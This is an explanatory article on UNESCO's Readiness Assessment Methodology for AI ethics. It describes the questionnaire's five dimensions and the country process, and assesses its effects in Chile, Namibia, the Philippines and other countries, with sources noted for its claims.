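# UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology for AI ethics

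## What the assessment asks and how a country carries it out

The Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) is a questionnaire and country-level process that UNESCO uses to help governments assess how prepared they are to govern artificial intelligence ethically. It is based on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding standard that member states adopted in November 2021. Each assessment ends in a country report with findings and policy recommendations. UNESCO does not score or rank the countries. By late 2025, more than 70 countries were using the RAM.

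### The Recommendation and paragraph 49

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has 141 numbered paragraphs. It begins with values and principles, then covers eleven policy areas, including data, gender, the environment, education, labour and health. It is not a treaty, and in the adopting text the General Conference (the assembly of member states) recommends that governments apply it "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures suit their constitutions.

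The RAM originates in paragraph 49, where member states accepted that they would be "at different stages of readiness" and that they might differ in scientific, technological, economic, educational, legal, regulatory, infrastructural, societal and cultural terms. They also called readiness "a dynamic status", so any assessment holds only for the time when it is made. The paragraph commits UNESCO to producing a readiness assessment methodology for "interested Member States", so the assessment is voluntary. It also commits UNESCO to supporting those states in other ways, including with a methodology for Ethical Impact Assessment, which deals with individual AI systems. Under paragraph 131, on monitoring and evaluation, governments likewise monitor their own policies and UNESCO supplies them with tools.

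According to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), the secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, did desk research to turn the list in paragraph 49 into concrete indicators and wrote a "zero draft" with five dimensions. It then took the draft to more than 20 outside experts, who served in a personal capacity. The experts split into five sub-groups, one for each dimension, and the secretariat revised the text in response to their comments. UNESCO launched the RAM in Prague on 13 December 2022, at the first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, its recurring meeting on the subject, and published the document in 2023.

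### The general questions and the five dimensions

The assessment begins with five general questions. UNESCO asks whether the government plans to implement the Recommendation, for example through a national AI ethics commission, whether it has identified sectors that need intervention, and whether it tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in a public service. UNESCO also asks which ministries are responsible for AI and what the main obstacles to regulating it are. The question about obstacles appears only once, but UNESCO wants countries to answer it throughout the assessment because a shortage of money calls for a different remedy from a political obstacle.

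The rest of the questionnaire is divided into five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical and infrastructural. Each consists of indicators, which are either statistics (quantitative) or questions (qualitative), the latter usually about whether a law or policy exists and what it contains. Excluding follow-up questions, there are about 60 quantitative and 30 qualitative indicators, but the mix varies widely between dimensions. In the legal dimension, 13 of the 15 indicators are questions about laws, policies and programmes, while in the scientific and educational dimension, 26 of the 31 are statistics.

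The legal dimension includes a question on whether the country has a data protection law, with eleven follow-ups, such as whether people can delete their data and whether the law provides for compensation. Other questions deal more directly with AI, including whether a citizen can use the freedom of information act to learn how public bodies use AI systems, whether officials need special approval before they buy one, and whether a court or regulator can demand information about a system's inner workings.

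The social and cultural dimension is the broadest. It covers the gender gap in internet use, the numbers of high-performing girls and boys who expect to work in science or engineering at the age of 30, public trust in AI, and whether enough online material exists to train AI systems in the country's indigenous languages. It also covers whether environmental policy accounts for AI's use of land and water. As an example of what this dimension can reveal, UNESCO (2025) reported in a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development that women in Senegal make up fewer than 30% of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

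The scientific and educational dimension starts with common statistics such as spending on research and development as a share of GDP (0.2% in Indonesia, according to UNESCO) and the number of AI publications. A more unusual indicator is the number of Kaggle grandmasters per capita. Grandmaster is the highest title on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the most accurate model. In a small country, one person moving abroad could reduce that figure to zero. Another indicator is the number of AI ethics conferences per year per capita, which gives a country of 500,000 people with one conference the same score as a country of 50 million with a hundred. Such figures may be informative for a large country with an established AI sector, but for many of the countries that use the RAM they will mostly be noise.

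The economic dimension is the shortest. It includes the share of job advertisements that require AI skills, high-tech exports as a share of trade, and whether the government has a strategy for workers whose jobs AI affects. It also contains an error in the indicator for companies' spending on AI services, which is measured as a share of intermediate consumption (goods and services used up in production) in "SIC 62", an industry code. A footnote defines SIC 62 as securities and commodity brokers, its meaning in the American classification, so a team that followed the footnote would measure brokers' spending on AI. A few lines later, the same code refers to computer programming, its meaning in the British classification.

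For the technical and infrastructural dimension, the team collects figures on access to electricity, 3G coverage, download speeds and the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre. In Kenya, UNESCO reported that internet connectivity was 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones, and that most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. In its introduction to this dimension, UNESCO says the assessment will also cover supercomputers, but no indicator counts them or the specialised chips used to train large AI models.

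### One question in full: the national AI strategy

The first indicator in the legal dimension, "Does your country have a national AI strategy?", shows how the qualitative part of the questionnaire works. If the answer is no, the team looks for laws or strategies that affect AI indirectly, such as a privacy law, an anti-discrimination law or a general digital strategy. Either way, the team has to name the documents and link to them. Ten follow-up questions come next.

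Two of the questions are about whether the team behind the strategy was diverse (UNESCO mentions men, women and minorities) and whether the government consulted academics, business executives, civil society and others. Three are about whether the strategy has an ethical component, refers to AI's effects on human rights, and requires an impact assessment before anyone deploys AI in certain domains. UNESCO also checks whether the strategy could work in practice, with three questions on whether it has a detailed implementation plan, a body or working group in charge, and a budget for the proposed measures. The last two are about whether the strategy provides for monitoring and evaluation, and whether anyone has assessed its efficacy.

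If a country's AI strategy has a chapter on ethics and followed a broad consultation, but the country never set aside money for it, the team would record a yes on ethics, a yes on consultation and a no on budget, with the evidence for each. The team does not add the answers up to a total. It would discuss the missing budget in the country report, which might include a recommendation to fund the strategy or to make one ministry responsible for it.

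The follow-up questions are an improvement on simply counting strategies, but a government can still earn most of the ten yeses with a well-written document. The efficacy question, which UNESCO attaches to nearly every law and policy in the questionnaire, is also weaker than it looks. The team answers yes if someone has evaluated the law and no otherwise, however good or poor the law is. UNESCO's guidance partly addresses these weaknesses by encouraging country teams to add details that no question covers and to consider whether points like budget and monitoring matter for other policies too.

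### Figures from existing indices

For many of the quantitative indicators, UNESCO points to an existing public dataset, and teams or UNESCO itself can fill in the answers before the national work begins. The table shows some of these datasets.

| Dimension | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Cybersecurity score | Comparitech, a consumer technology website |
| Legal | Open data score | Open Data Inventory |
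| Social and cultural | Online services and e-participation scores | United Nations e-government database |
| Social and cultural | Trust in government websites and apps | Inclusive Internet Index |
| Social and cultural | Pupils who expect a career in science or engineering | OECD's PISA tests, 2018 |
| Scientific and educational | AI publications and contributions to AI software on GitHub | OECD's AI observatory |
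| Scientific and educational | Data science ranking | Coursera, an online course provider |
| Economic | AI skills and concentration of AI talent | Stanford University's AI Index |
| Economic | High-tech exports | Global Innovation Index, 2022 |
| Technical and infrastructural | Mobile and broadband subscriptions | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) |
| Technical and infrastructural | Download speed | Speedtest Global Index |
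| Technical and infrastructural | Access to electricity | World Bank |

These sources vary in quality. World Bank and ITU statistics are standard references, while the cybersecurity score comes from a page in the VPN and privacy section of a company's blog. AI talent concentration is the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills or AI jobs, so the figure depends on who in a country has a LinkedIn profile. Some datasets also leave out countries, in which case UNESCO says the team can use local data "even if not fully comparable". A government can also correct a figure that it considers out of date. Both rules make sense for a report about one country, but they make it harder to compare reports, which UNESCO hopes governments will do to learn from each other.

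Teams do not have to answer every question. UNESCO acknowledges that the questionnaire's length can make that impossible, but it wants enough information to cover every category within each dimension.

### From political backing to a country report

In an annex for its field offices, UNESCO gives an example of the country process that each office can adapt to local circumstances and available funding.

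UNESCO first chooses a country, either at a government's request or after consultations between its headquarters and field offices. It then seeks the backing of senior politicians, so that ministries will cooperate with the researchers, and at the same time sets up a national stakeholder team. Ideally this team has a specialist from the UNESCO field office, someone from the country's National Commission for UNESCO, an official from the ministry in charge of AI or digital policy, and officials from other ministries such as education or research. It also includes people from civil society and business, as well as academics, preferably from law, public policy, economics and computer science.

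The RAM is unclear about who leads the assessment. In the main text, an independent consultant or research organisation conducts it with support from the national stakeholder team. In the annex, the team leads, and a local consultant "could be hired" to coordinate it and compile its contributions. Where money is short, one consultant may cover several countries. According to a 2023 ITEdgeNews report, *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy*, UNESCO hires national experts to conduct the assessment. Under any of these arrangements, officials from the ministry responsible for AI help assess the government's handling of AI. UNESCO needs them because they hold much of the information, but their involvement limits how independent the result can be.

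A staff member at UNESCO's headquarters supports each team, and an international expert in AI ethics can join if necessary. UNESCO has a network of such experts, called AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) dates the network's launch to the Global Forum of February 2024, although ITEdgeNews had reported a launch in June 2023 under a slightly different name.

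The public part begins with a national launch event. Politicians declare their support, the stakeholder team presents itself, UNESCO trains the team in the Recommendation and the RAM, and everyone agrees on a plan with milestones. The consultancy PMCG and UNESCO jointly hosted Ukraine's launch in Kyiv for senior government representatives and people working on AI and digital policy. PMCG describes the event in *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*.

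Data collection follows, with an optional mid-term workshop to find out what is still missing. At that stage, UNESCO may have to go back to its political backers to get data that ministries have been slow to release. Towards the end, the team presents a draft country report to a broader set of stakeholders at a concluding workshop and takes their comments.

UNESCO then circulates the final report within the country and publishes it on its online observatory, which ITU describes as the home for results from all participating countries. The report includes a roadmap, which UNESCO draws up in consultation with the government. The roadmap identifies the institutions that the country should build or strengthen to implement the Recommendation, in line with its own priorities. The government can later ask UNESCO for a new assessment to measure its progress on the roadmap, and UNESCO keeps the documents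 from the first round for that purpose. UNESCO calls the process "cyclical", but the repeat is voluntary, like the first assessment, and the annex sets no deadline for it.

### The Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO launched a second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, in Prague on the same day. It examines a single AI system, while the RAM examines a country. If a welfare ministry wanted to buy software that sorts benefit claims, the RAM would establish whether the country has procurement rules for AI and a way for claimants to seek redress. The Ethical Impact Assessment would examine how that software could affect claimants' rights, who might lose out, and how the ministry should test and monitor it.

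In paragraphs 50 to 53 of the Recommendation, UNESCO's member states agreed that impact assessments of AI systems should cover human rights, labour rights, the environment and wider social effects, with particular attention to vulnerable people. They also agreed that developers should test systems that may endanger human rights before putting them on the market, under real-world conditions if necessary. Governments should set out a procedure for the assessments, especially for public authorities, and monitoring should continue throughout a system's life.

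UNESCO presents the Ethical Impact Assessment only at the concluding workshop of the country process, in light of the draft findings, and the national stakeholder team discusses whether and how to adopt it. This order is sensible because by then the team knows whether any law requires impact assessments and which body could carry them out. Without that information, it would not be obvious who would use the tool.

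### Countries and funders

In 2023, ITEdgeNews reported that UNESCO would support more than 50 countries. UNESCO wrote in its November 2025 submission that implementation was under way in over 70. Others have started since, including Kazakhstan, whose launch AI Spectrum India reported in May 2026 (*Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*). A country that is "implementing" the RAM may have just held a launch event or may have finished, so these totals are not counts of published reports.

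Much of the money comes from three outside funders. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, has paid for assessments in three rounds, of four, five and six countries. The third round also covers follow-up work, a synthesis of the completed assessments and a revision of the methodology. The government of Japan financed a pilot in six countries, an extension to twelve more, and a second project in another six, focused on Africa and small island states. The European Commission's department for international partnerships is supporting 18 countries as they try out both the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment, and its project also set up the expert network.

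| Funder | Countries in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 4, 5 and 6 | 15 |
| Government of Japan | 6, 12 and 6 | 24 |
| European Commission | 18 | 18 |

That makes 57 countries if none appears twice, so at least a dozen must have paid in some other way. Donors' interests have also had some influence on where assessments take place. The clearest example is Japan's focus on Africa and small islands. According to UNESCO, the first four countries the McGovern Foundation supported were Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. Chile was the first country to complete an assessment.

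## Chile, the first country assessed, and others in Latin America and the Caribbean

Chile completed its assessment in under a year, and UNESCO published the country report in 2023. According to Índice Latam's *RAM Methodology*, UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with the Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation. Foresight prepared the diagnosis and drafted the report, while the ministry coordinated the regional workshops and helped gather information. The ministry was also updating Chile's 2021 national AI policy, so it had an immediate use for the assessment. This makes it hard to tell which later changes came from the assessment and which the ministry would have made anyway.

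### The consultation

In June and July 2023, the ministry and UNESCO held six regional round tables, on work in Antofagasta, democracy in Valparaíso, government in Santiago, regulation in Araucanía, the environment in Magallanes, and health, education and security in Bío Bío. According to UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), more than 200 people came in person and more than 100 experts joined online sessions. They used a method called backcasting, imagining good and bad versions of Chile in 2050 and then working backwards to what the country has to do now.

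In Antofagasta, a mining region, participants hoped that AI could take over dangerous jobs but worried that it would replace people faster than they could find new roles. In Magallanes, in the far south, participants discussed using AI to predict environmental damage and the energy that large AI models consume. Foresight Consulting (2024) later concluded that visions of AI vary across Chile, with the north interested in mining and the south in the environment. But the organisers had assigned the theme of work to the north and the environment to the south. A comparison between regions would have required giving them all the same theme. Foresight acknowledges that participants in such events are usually self-selected and may not represent the country.

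Government officials had their own committee, which first met on 4 August 2023. Foresight found it hard to get time and useful answers from officials individually. It found that as a group they were eager to share how they used AI "(even if they are not!)", as long as nobody called it an evaluation. Group meetings are a good way to get officials talking, but also give them a reason to exaggerate in front of their colleagues.

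### What the assessment found

Chile did well on connectivity. Its average fixed broadband speed was 229 Mbps in June 2023, among the fastest in the world. In 2022, however, 70% of people in urban areas had access to high-speed fixed networks, compared with 10% in rural areas. The gap was much smaller when mobile networks were included, with access at almost 100% in urban areas and 78% in rural areas.

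Chile spent 0.34% of its GDP on research and development in 2020, among the lowest shares in the OECD. This figure is for gross expenditure, which includes what companies spend, although UNESCO calls it public spending in the foreword and its launch notice.

In the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, about 38% of boys and 23% of girls expected to work in science or engineering at age 30, although their science scores were almost the same (445 and 442). UNESCO's launch notice presents these as figures for men and women. Among adults, 0.93% of men and 0.43% of women counted as AI talent in 2022.

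The legal findings were less favorable. Chile's data protection law dated from 1999, no single authority enforced it, and Congress had approved only four of sixty proposed amendments. Chile also had no law on how the government buys AI systems, no duty to tell people when they are dealing with one, and no specific mechanism for compensating people harmed by AI.

Some of the statistics are shaky, as one would expect given the questionnaire's mix of sources. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, counted 458 Chilean AI publications for 2022, while the OECD counted 1,383, although both started from the same database. UNESCO also reports Chile's overall Coursera rank, 72nd of 102 countries, as its rank in data science. In data science, Chile came fourth of the 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries and territories listed, behind Venezuela, Peru and Ecuador. Chile had one Kaggle grandmaster.

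The most useful finding may be that Chile rarely checks whether its policies work. UNESCO noted that many programmes had not been evaluated. A rare exception was a scheme that gave laptops to schoolchildren. The government's budget office found no evidence that the laptops improved marks or attendance, or that pupils used technology more for studying. Yet UNESCO gave low priority to its recommendation to create mechanisms for evaluating the national AI policy.

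### The recommendations

UNESCO made 20 recommendations, each with a timeframe between 2023 and 2026 and at least one responsible institution.

UNESCO's first recommendation for Chile was to give maximum urgency to two bills already in Congress, one on data protection and one on cybersecurity, which it considered the legal foundation for governing AI. It also wanted a specialised body to implement AI policy, monitor how people use AI systems and propose better rules. It thought future AI legislation should deal with different levels of risk, prohibit unacceptable uses such as mass surveillance without proper consent, and make clear who is responsible for harm.

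UNESCO also recommended that Chile set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time and with some rules relaxed or waived. Companies get more certainty about what they may do, and the regulator can see how a possible rule works before imposing it on everyone. UNESCO suggested starting with logistics, health, environmental care and the creative industries.

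It also proposed AI strategies for municipalities, modelled on those of Barcelona and Helsinki. Each municipality would first assess how prepared it was, and UNESCO suggested that international organisations help pay for pilots in rural areas. The idea was fairly new, and UNESCO admitted there was little experience to draw on.

In its recommendation on infrastructure, UNESCO advised Chile to simplify permits for data centres and to have a working group study AI's environmental impact. Both had the same timeframe, 2024 and 2025, so a government that followed the advice could have approved data centres before it knew how much water and energy they would use.

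### What was already under way

Chile had begun work on most of the main recommendations before UNESCO made them. The table shows the status of this work in 2023, according to the country report.

| Area | What UNESCO recommended | What Chile was already doing |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Give the bill maximum urgency | The bill was in its final stages in Congress |
| Cybersecurity | Give the bill maximum urgency | The bill, which included a new national agency, was in its second stage |
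| AI legislation | Discuss a bill and create a specialised body | Members of parliament had introduced a bill in April 2023 |
| National AI policy | Update it in line with the Recommendation | The ministry was updating it and planned to publish by the end of 2023 |
| Sandboxes | Set them up in critical areas | The economy ministry had discussed and prioritised sectors in 2021 |
| Open data | Set clear duties for public bodies to publish data | The digital government office was writing a technical standard and a data strategy |
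| Procurement | Add ethical principles to the purchasing rules | The procurement agency had issued model terms for AI projects in December 2022 |

An assessment can still speed up or improve work already under way, but if a law passes after the report, that is weak evidence that the report helped.

The cybersecurity bill became law in 2024, and the National Cybersecurity Agency started work in January 2025. Congress was already considering the bill before the assessment, so UNESCO could at most have added some pressure at the end.

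Data protection has taken longer. Congress passed the bill as Law 21.719, which created a Personal Data Protection Agency and was due to take effect in December 2026. Three years after UNESCO had asked for urgency, the government sought to postpone that date by a year to give companies, public bodies and the agency more time to prepare. A Senate committee unanimously backed the general idea of the postponement bill in October 2026 (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). The bill would also enlarge the agency's council from three members to five.

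Chile ranked 75th of 195 countries in the Open Data Inventory and had no official open data policy. Besides the technical standard and the strategy, the government was planning to relaunch its data portal in 2023, so even a clear improvement since then would be difficult to credit to UNESCO. In its November 2025 submission to a UN commission, UNESCO still used Chile as an example of poor coordination between ministries on data. It wrote that this had "resulted in" a lack of policies on AI and the environment and in gaps in officials' knowledge. The country report doesn't make this causal claim. It lists the coordination problem and the knowledge gaps as separate obstacles, and mentions the lack of policies on AI and the environment in a different chapter.

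### The updated AI policy

The government presented the updated policy on 2 May 2024 at an event attended by UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay. UNESCO (2024) announced that Chile had acted "following" its recommendations. According to Marca Chile (2024), which promotes the country abroad, Azoulay said that Chile had translated the assessment into concrete action.

Foresight gives a more modest and more believable account, in which the ministry already wanted to update the policy and the assessment was a "complementary exercise". This fits UNESCO's country report, which described the update as in progress. The assessment cannot have caused the update, but it may well have influenced its content. The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said that the process had used the results to identify gaps in governance. She also told Índice Latam that the recommendations had helped the ministry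 make progress on AI's cultural and social effects.

Culture is probably the part of the updated policy that the assessment is most likely to have influenced. Foresight lists generative AI's influence on the creative industries among the subjects that came out of the consultation, and UNESCO recommended a working group on it. The 2021 policy already mentioned AI and cultural heritage, but generative AI's influence on the creative industries was a newer concern. Índice Latam reports that the updated policy incorporated all the recommendations, but the policy could at most have adopted them as plans, because several depended on Congress or other institutions and some had timeframes running to 2026. Foresight, the ministry and UNESCO also had an interest in describing the exercise as a success.

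In December 2023, Chile's government issued a circular on the responsible use of AI tools in the public sector. UNESCO had recommended this kind of non-binding guidance, and the two ministries that issued the circular were among the institutions it had named to provide it. The recommendation may have influenced the circular, but Chile had already published a guide to ethics in public data projects in 2022.

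### The AI bill

President Gabriel Boric sent Congress a government AI bill on 7 May 2024. In the accompanying message, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024), he wrote that UNESCO's assessment had led to the policy update and to the need for new regulation. He also credited a Senate working group of more than 120 professionals and the Chamber of Deputies' work on the earlier bill of April 2023. In slides for a talk at the business organisation ICARE (2024), Etcheverry noted that the Chamber had heard from about 100 experts over eight months.

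The bill sorts uses of AI into four levels: unacceptable risk (which it prohibits), high risk, limited risk and no evident risk. UNESCO had asked for attention to risk levels and for prohibitions, but this resemblance is weak evidence that its advice shaped the bill. In his message, Boric compares the approach to the European Union's AI Act, which also has four levels, and UNESCO itself had advised Chile to study European regulation.

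The bill also provides for sandboxes, in which public bodies could let companies test AI systems for a limited period under an agreed plan. Companies that kept to the plan could avoid administrative penalties. For oversight, the government proposed a technical advisory council to define the risk levels and left sanctions to a data protection agency that did not yet exist, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). This arrangement fell short of the specialised body that UNESCO had in mind.

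CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* describes how the Chamber of Deputies merged the government's bill with the earlier one, approved the result and sent it to the Senate. Three academics at the Catholic University, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), criticised the merged bill's design in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*. After a change of government, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* reported in August 2026 that President José Antonio Kast's government planned to replace the entire text. The new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruent" and preferred to look to the United States and Singapore, with more emphasis on investment and innovation. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, Corvalán (2026) reported experts' warnings that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy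 without leaving people's rights unprotected.

Lincolao's draft also drew technical, legal and fiscal objections inside the government, from officials at the finance ministry and the presidency's ministry and from Kast's advisers, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One proposal would have reduced public revenue by letting technology firms write off the full cost of investments against tax at an accelerated rate.

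By early November 2026, a Senate committee had unanimously approved the existing bill in general terms without waiting any longer for the government's amendments. This cleared the bill for a vote by the full Senate, and the committee set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments, including the government's. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* describes the text as still inspired by the European act, with bans on social scoring and, apart from narrow exceptions, on real-time biometric identification in public places. Two and a half years after Boric introduced his bill, Chile still had no AI law, and the government wanted a different law from the one he had proposed.

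UNESCO had partly foreseen this. Its country report lists the four-year presidential term as one of the obstacles, because it makes long-term policy difficult. In the same report, UNESCO praised Chile's "exceptional policy continuity" because the AI policy had survived the 2022 change of government, and attributed this partly to broad participation. The 2023 consultation was also broad, but the next government still tried to replace the bill.

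### Other countries in the region

In 2024, Índice Latam counted 14 Latin American countries carrying out the assessment. Reports on Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were due within months. Natalia González, UNESCO's regional coordinator for AI ethics, said the organisation was using Uruguay and Chile as examples for the rest of the world.

UNESCO's report on Chile drew on the experience of Brazil, which was in the same pilot group. Brazil's data protection authority had recently called for proposals for a sandbox to make algorithms more transparent. UNESCO presented this as a model for Chile, along with a Colombian sandbox in which firms develop AI tools that protect privacy. Countries can borrow ideas like these without comparable statistics, so borrowing may be a more realistic way for them to learn from each other's reports than comparing indicators.

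Mexico, whose report UNESCO published in 2024, started from a weaker position than Chile, which could use the assessment to revise an existing policy. Mexico had published an AI strategy in 2018, earlier than most of the region, but the government that took office that December dropped it, so the country had no national strategy in force when it was assessed.

The Caribbean island of Curaçao, which has roughly 150,000 people and is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, had its assessment in 2025. A single Kaggle grandmaster there would give it a per-capita rate more than 100 times Chile's. In Trinidad and Tobago, UNESCO worked with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which has its own AI assessment, and the two held a joint workshop in February 2026 to validate the findings. A joint exercise spares officials in a small administration from answering two sets of similar questions.

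## Assessments in Africa, Asia and Europe: Namibia, the Philippines, India and the Netherlands

Chile already had an AI policy when its assessment began, whereas Namibia had neither an AI policy nor a data protection law. The Philippines had two national AI strategies from two departments, India's government had already chosen light regulation, and the Netherlands could pay for its own assessment.

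### Namibia

The National Commission on Research, Science and Technology (NCRST), a state body that coordinates and funds Namibian research, carried out Namibia's assessment with UNESCO and the education ministry. Japan's government supported it, according to TechAfrica News' *Namibia Unveils Landmark AI Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). The assessment report came out in August 2025.

Namibia had no law specific to AI. It had an Access to Information Act and an Electronic Transactions Act, but a 2023 data protection bill and a cybercrime bill were still drafts. According to *African Strategies for Tapping into Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an analysis by the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, the data protection bill would cover both automated and manual processing and give people recourse against profiling and discriminatory algorithms. Meanwhile, the government was planning to digitise public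 services that rely on personal data. Van der Walt reports in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready* that UNESCO's Lidia Brito drew attention to this mismatch.

UNESCO also found that responsibility for digital policy was spread across too many bodies. The ministry of information and communication technology (ICT) runs digital policy, the education ministry handles innovation, the NCRST regulates science and technology, and the Prime Minister's office manages data and computing in the public sector. Because their mandates are unclear and they coordinate little, these bodies could easily duplicate each other's work.

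Infrastructure was another weakness. In 2023, only 1,311 of Namibia's 2,004 schools had an internet connection.

UNESCO recommended specific AI regulations and a "national responsible AI institute". It also wanted rigorous testing of AI systems in critical infrastructure, a gender policy that takes account of digital technology, and local AI strategies that include indigenous languages. It named nine priority sectors for AI applications, from food security to logistics, and saw strong potential in broadcasting and tourism. Eleven sectors are too many to focus on for Namibia, a country of about three million people. The NCRST has since chosen a shorter list of health, agriculture, water and energy.

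That shorter list comes from *Namibia* (Peters, Hamukoshi and Van Rooyen, 2026), an account by the NCRST's chief executive and two of its staff. The NCRST was partly assessing itself in the readiness report, and did so favourably. They also mention that the report treats the NCRST's research funding as evidence of "concrete commitment" to AI. One of the grants they cite was for processing and selling indigenous food products, which is not obviously an AI project.

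### Amugongo's objections

Lameck Amugongo, an AI specialist and ethics adviser based in Europe, soon disagreed with those who had hailed the report as a landmark, in *AI is more than a readiness assessment report* (Amugongo, 2025). The article also ran on allAfrica as *Why Namibia's Ai Future Won't Be Found in a Report*.

Amugongo's main complaint was that the report offered little new, and he is right. In 2022, a government task force on the "fourth industrial revolution", a common label for AI and related technologies, had already called for a national AI institute, better digital skills, stronger infrastructure and ethical rules. The task force had also recommended a national AI working group, according to allAfrica's *AI Law On the Cards* (2025). The NCRST set one up, and the group then contributed to UNESCO's assessment, which explains the overlap.

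Namibia still had no AI institute in August 2025, so there was good reason to recommend one again. But if the government had not acted on the earlier recommendation for three years, it was probably not because it was unaware of the need.

Amugongo also objected that the report confused AI policy with general ICT policy such as data protection. He pointed out that the United States leads the world in AI without a unified federal data protection law. The American example shows that a country can build AI without such a law, but UNESCO was asking whether citizens are safe without one. A hospital that uses AI to predict who will fall ill needs patients' data, so a data protection law would apply to it even if Namibia never passed an AI act.

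The objection is stronger against other parts of the report. UNESCO counted e-procurement and e-health projects as signs of progress, though such projects could appear in a report on almost any digital technology. But Amugongo's own main proposal, electricity and computer labs for rural schools, is also general digital policy.

Amugongo thought the "millions" spent on such reports could pay for AI training in all 121 constituencies, or for upgrading 14 rural schools a year. He gave no figure for the cost of this assessment, and because Japan supported it, Namibia could not simply have moved the money to schools. Japan might have agreed to fund computer labs instead, and he could fairly argue that this would have been better. But at 14 schools a year, it would take almost 50 years to reach as many schools as lacked an internet connection in 2023.

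His remark that OpenAI built ChatGPT without a readiness assessment is a weaker argument, because OpenAI is a company that makes AI models, while a government also has to decide how hospitals, banks and the police may use them.

Amugongo was more convincing on universities. UNESCO noted that two Namibian universities worked on AI and offered related degrees. He replied that their AI research output was almost non-existent, and that a bachelor's degree in AI means little if the lecturers lack practical expertise. The RAM counts AI publications, so it can detect low research output. It is much less likely to detect a lack of expertise among lecturers, because a list of degree programmes doesn't show how good the teaching is.

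### What Namibia has done since

In September 2025, ICT minister Emma Theofelus told Parliament that the government was preparing an AI act, and an official said the ministry had already written a draft. The NCRST opened the National AI Institute on 23 September 2026. *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps* (Whitehead, 2026) links the institute's design to gaps found by the country's "own assessment", presumably the one with UNESCO. The task force had proposed an institute first, so UNESCO deserves at most part of the credit.

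In October 2026, the cabinet told the ICT ministry and the Prime Minister's office to write a policy on how civil servants should use AI, according to *Govt AI policy in the works to guide civil servants* (Shiimi, 2026).

Legislation has been slower. The government reported in its 2026/27 budget documents that a cabinet committee had approved the data protection bill and that the justice ministry was reviewing it further. Kaira reported in *Cybercrime bill heads to parliament* that drafting of the cybercrime bill was complete.

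Sources disagree on whether Namibia has launched its national AI strategy. The Brief's *Parliament urges tighter AI regulation amid growing digital risks* (2026) described it in January as "recently launched". Peters and colleagues, who are in a better position to know because their commission is developing the strategy, wrote in the same year that Namibia did not yet have one.

### Other African countries and the African Union

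According to Gaiseb in *Namibia assesses AI readiness*, Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe were also assessing their readiness. UNESCO reported that 15% of people in South Africa had basic ICT skills and 5% had advanced skills, against global averages of roughly 44% and 7.5%. UNESCO advised giving priority to advanced ICT and AI training, although the much larger gap in basic skills suggests starting there.

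In Senegal, UNESCO found that farming tools and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas did not work well in rural areas or in local languages. It did not name the tools. In Kenya, where rural areas are much less connected than cities, UNESCO warned that most of the population could be excluded from advanced research.

Egypt launched its report in 2025 with funding from the European Union. According to Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report*, the recommendations feed into the country's second AI strategy (2025–2030), although the report was not yet public when it was launched.

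UNESCO also uses the results of 28 African assessments to support the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and its implementation with money and guidance. The strategy dates from July 2024, a year before Namibia's report, so Namibia's findings could influence only the implementation.

Many of the 28 were probably unfinished when UNESCO drew on them. During India's assessment in 2025, UNESCO's Eunsong Kim said that only ten countries had completed their reports and 72 others were still working on theirs, according to the Indian news site The Mainstream. Unfinished assessments can still provide useful information, but nobody outside the process can check it.

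### The Philippines

UNESCO held workshops in Manila, Cebu and Davao from November 2023 and handed over the Philippine report to the Department of Science and Technology (DOST) on 28 November 2025. The table shows the main findings reported in Manila Bulletin's *Is PH ready for the AI gold rush?* (2025), a column by a member of the country's National Innovation Council.

| Subject | What UNESCO found |
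|---|---|
| Economic growth | AI could add about ₱2.8 trillion to GDP by 2030 if companies adopt it effectively |
| Jobs | AI is likely to complement almost three quarters of the jobs most exposed to it |
| Education | About 91% of children in late primary school struggle to understand a text for their age |
| Research | The government spends 0.3% of GDP on research and development, against a UNESCO benchmark of 1% |
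| Infrastructure | Internet access is expensive and often unreliable, and electricity costs are among the highest in the region |
| Coordination | Two departments each had their own national AI strategy |

The columnist concluded from the figure on jobs that AI would give call centre agents better tools and not necessarily replace them. But an average for all highly exposed jobs does not show what will happen in call centres, which may well belong to the remaining quarter. UNESCO wrote the report in late 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then.

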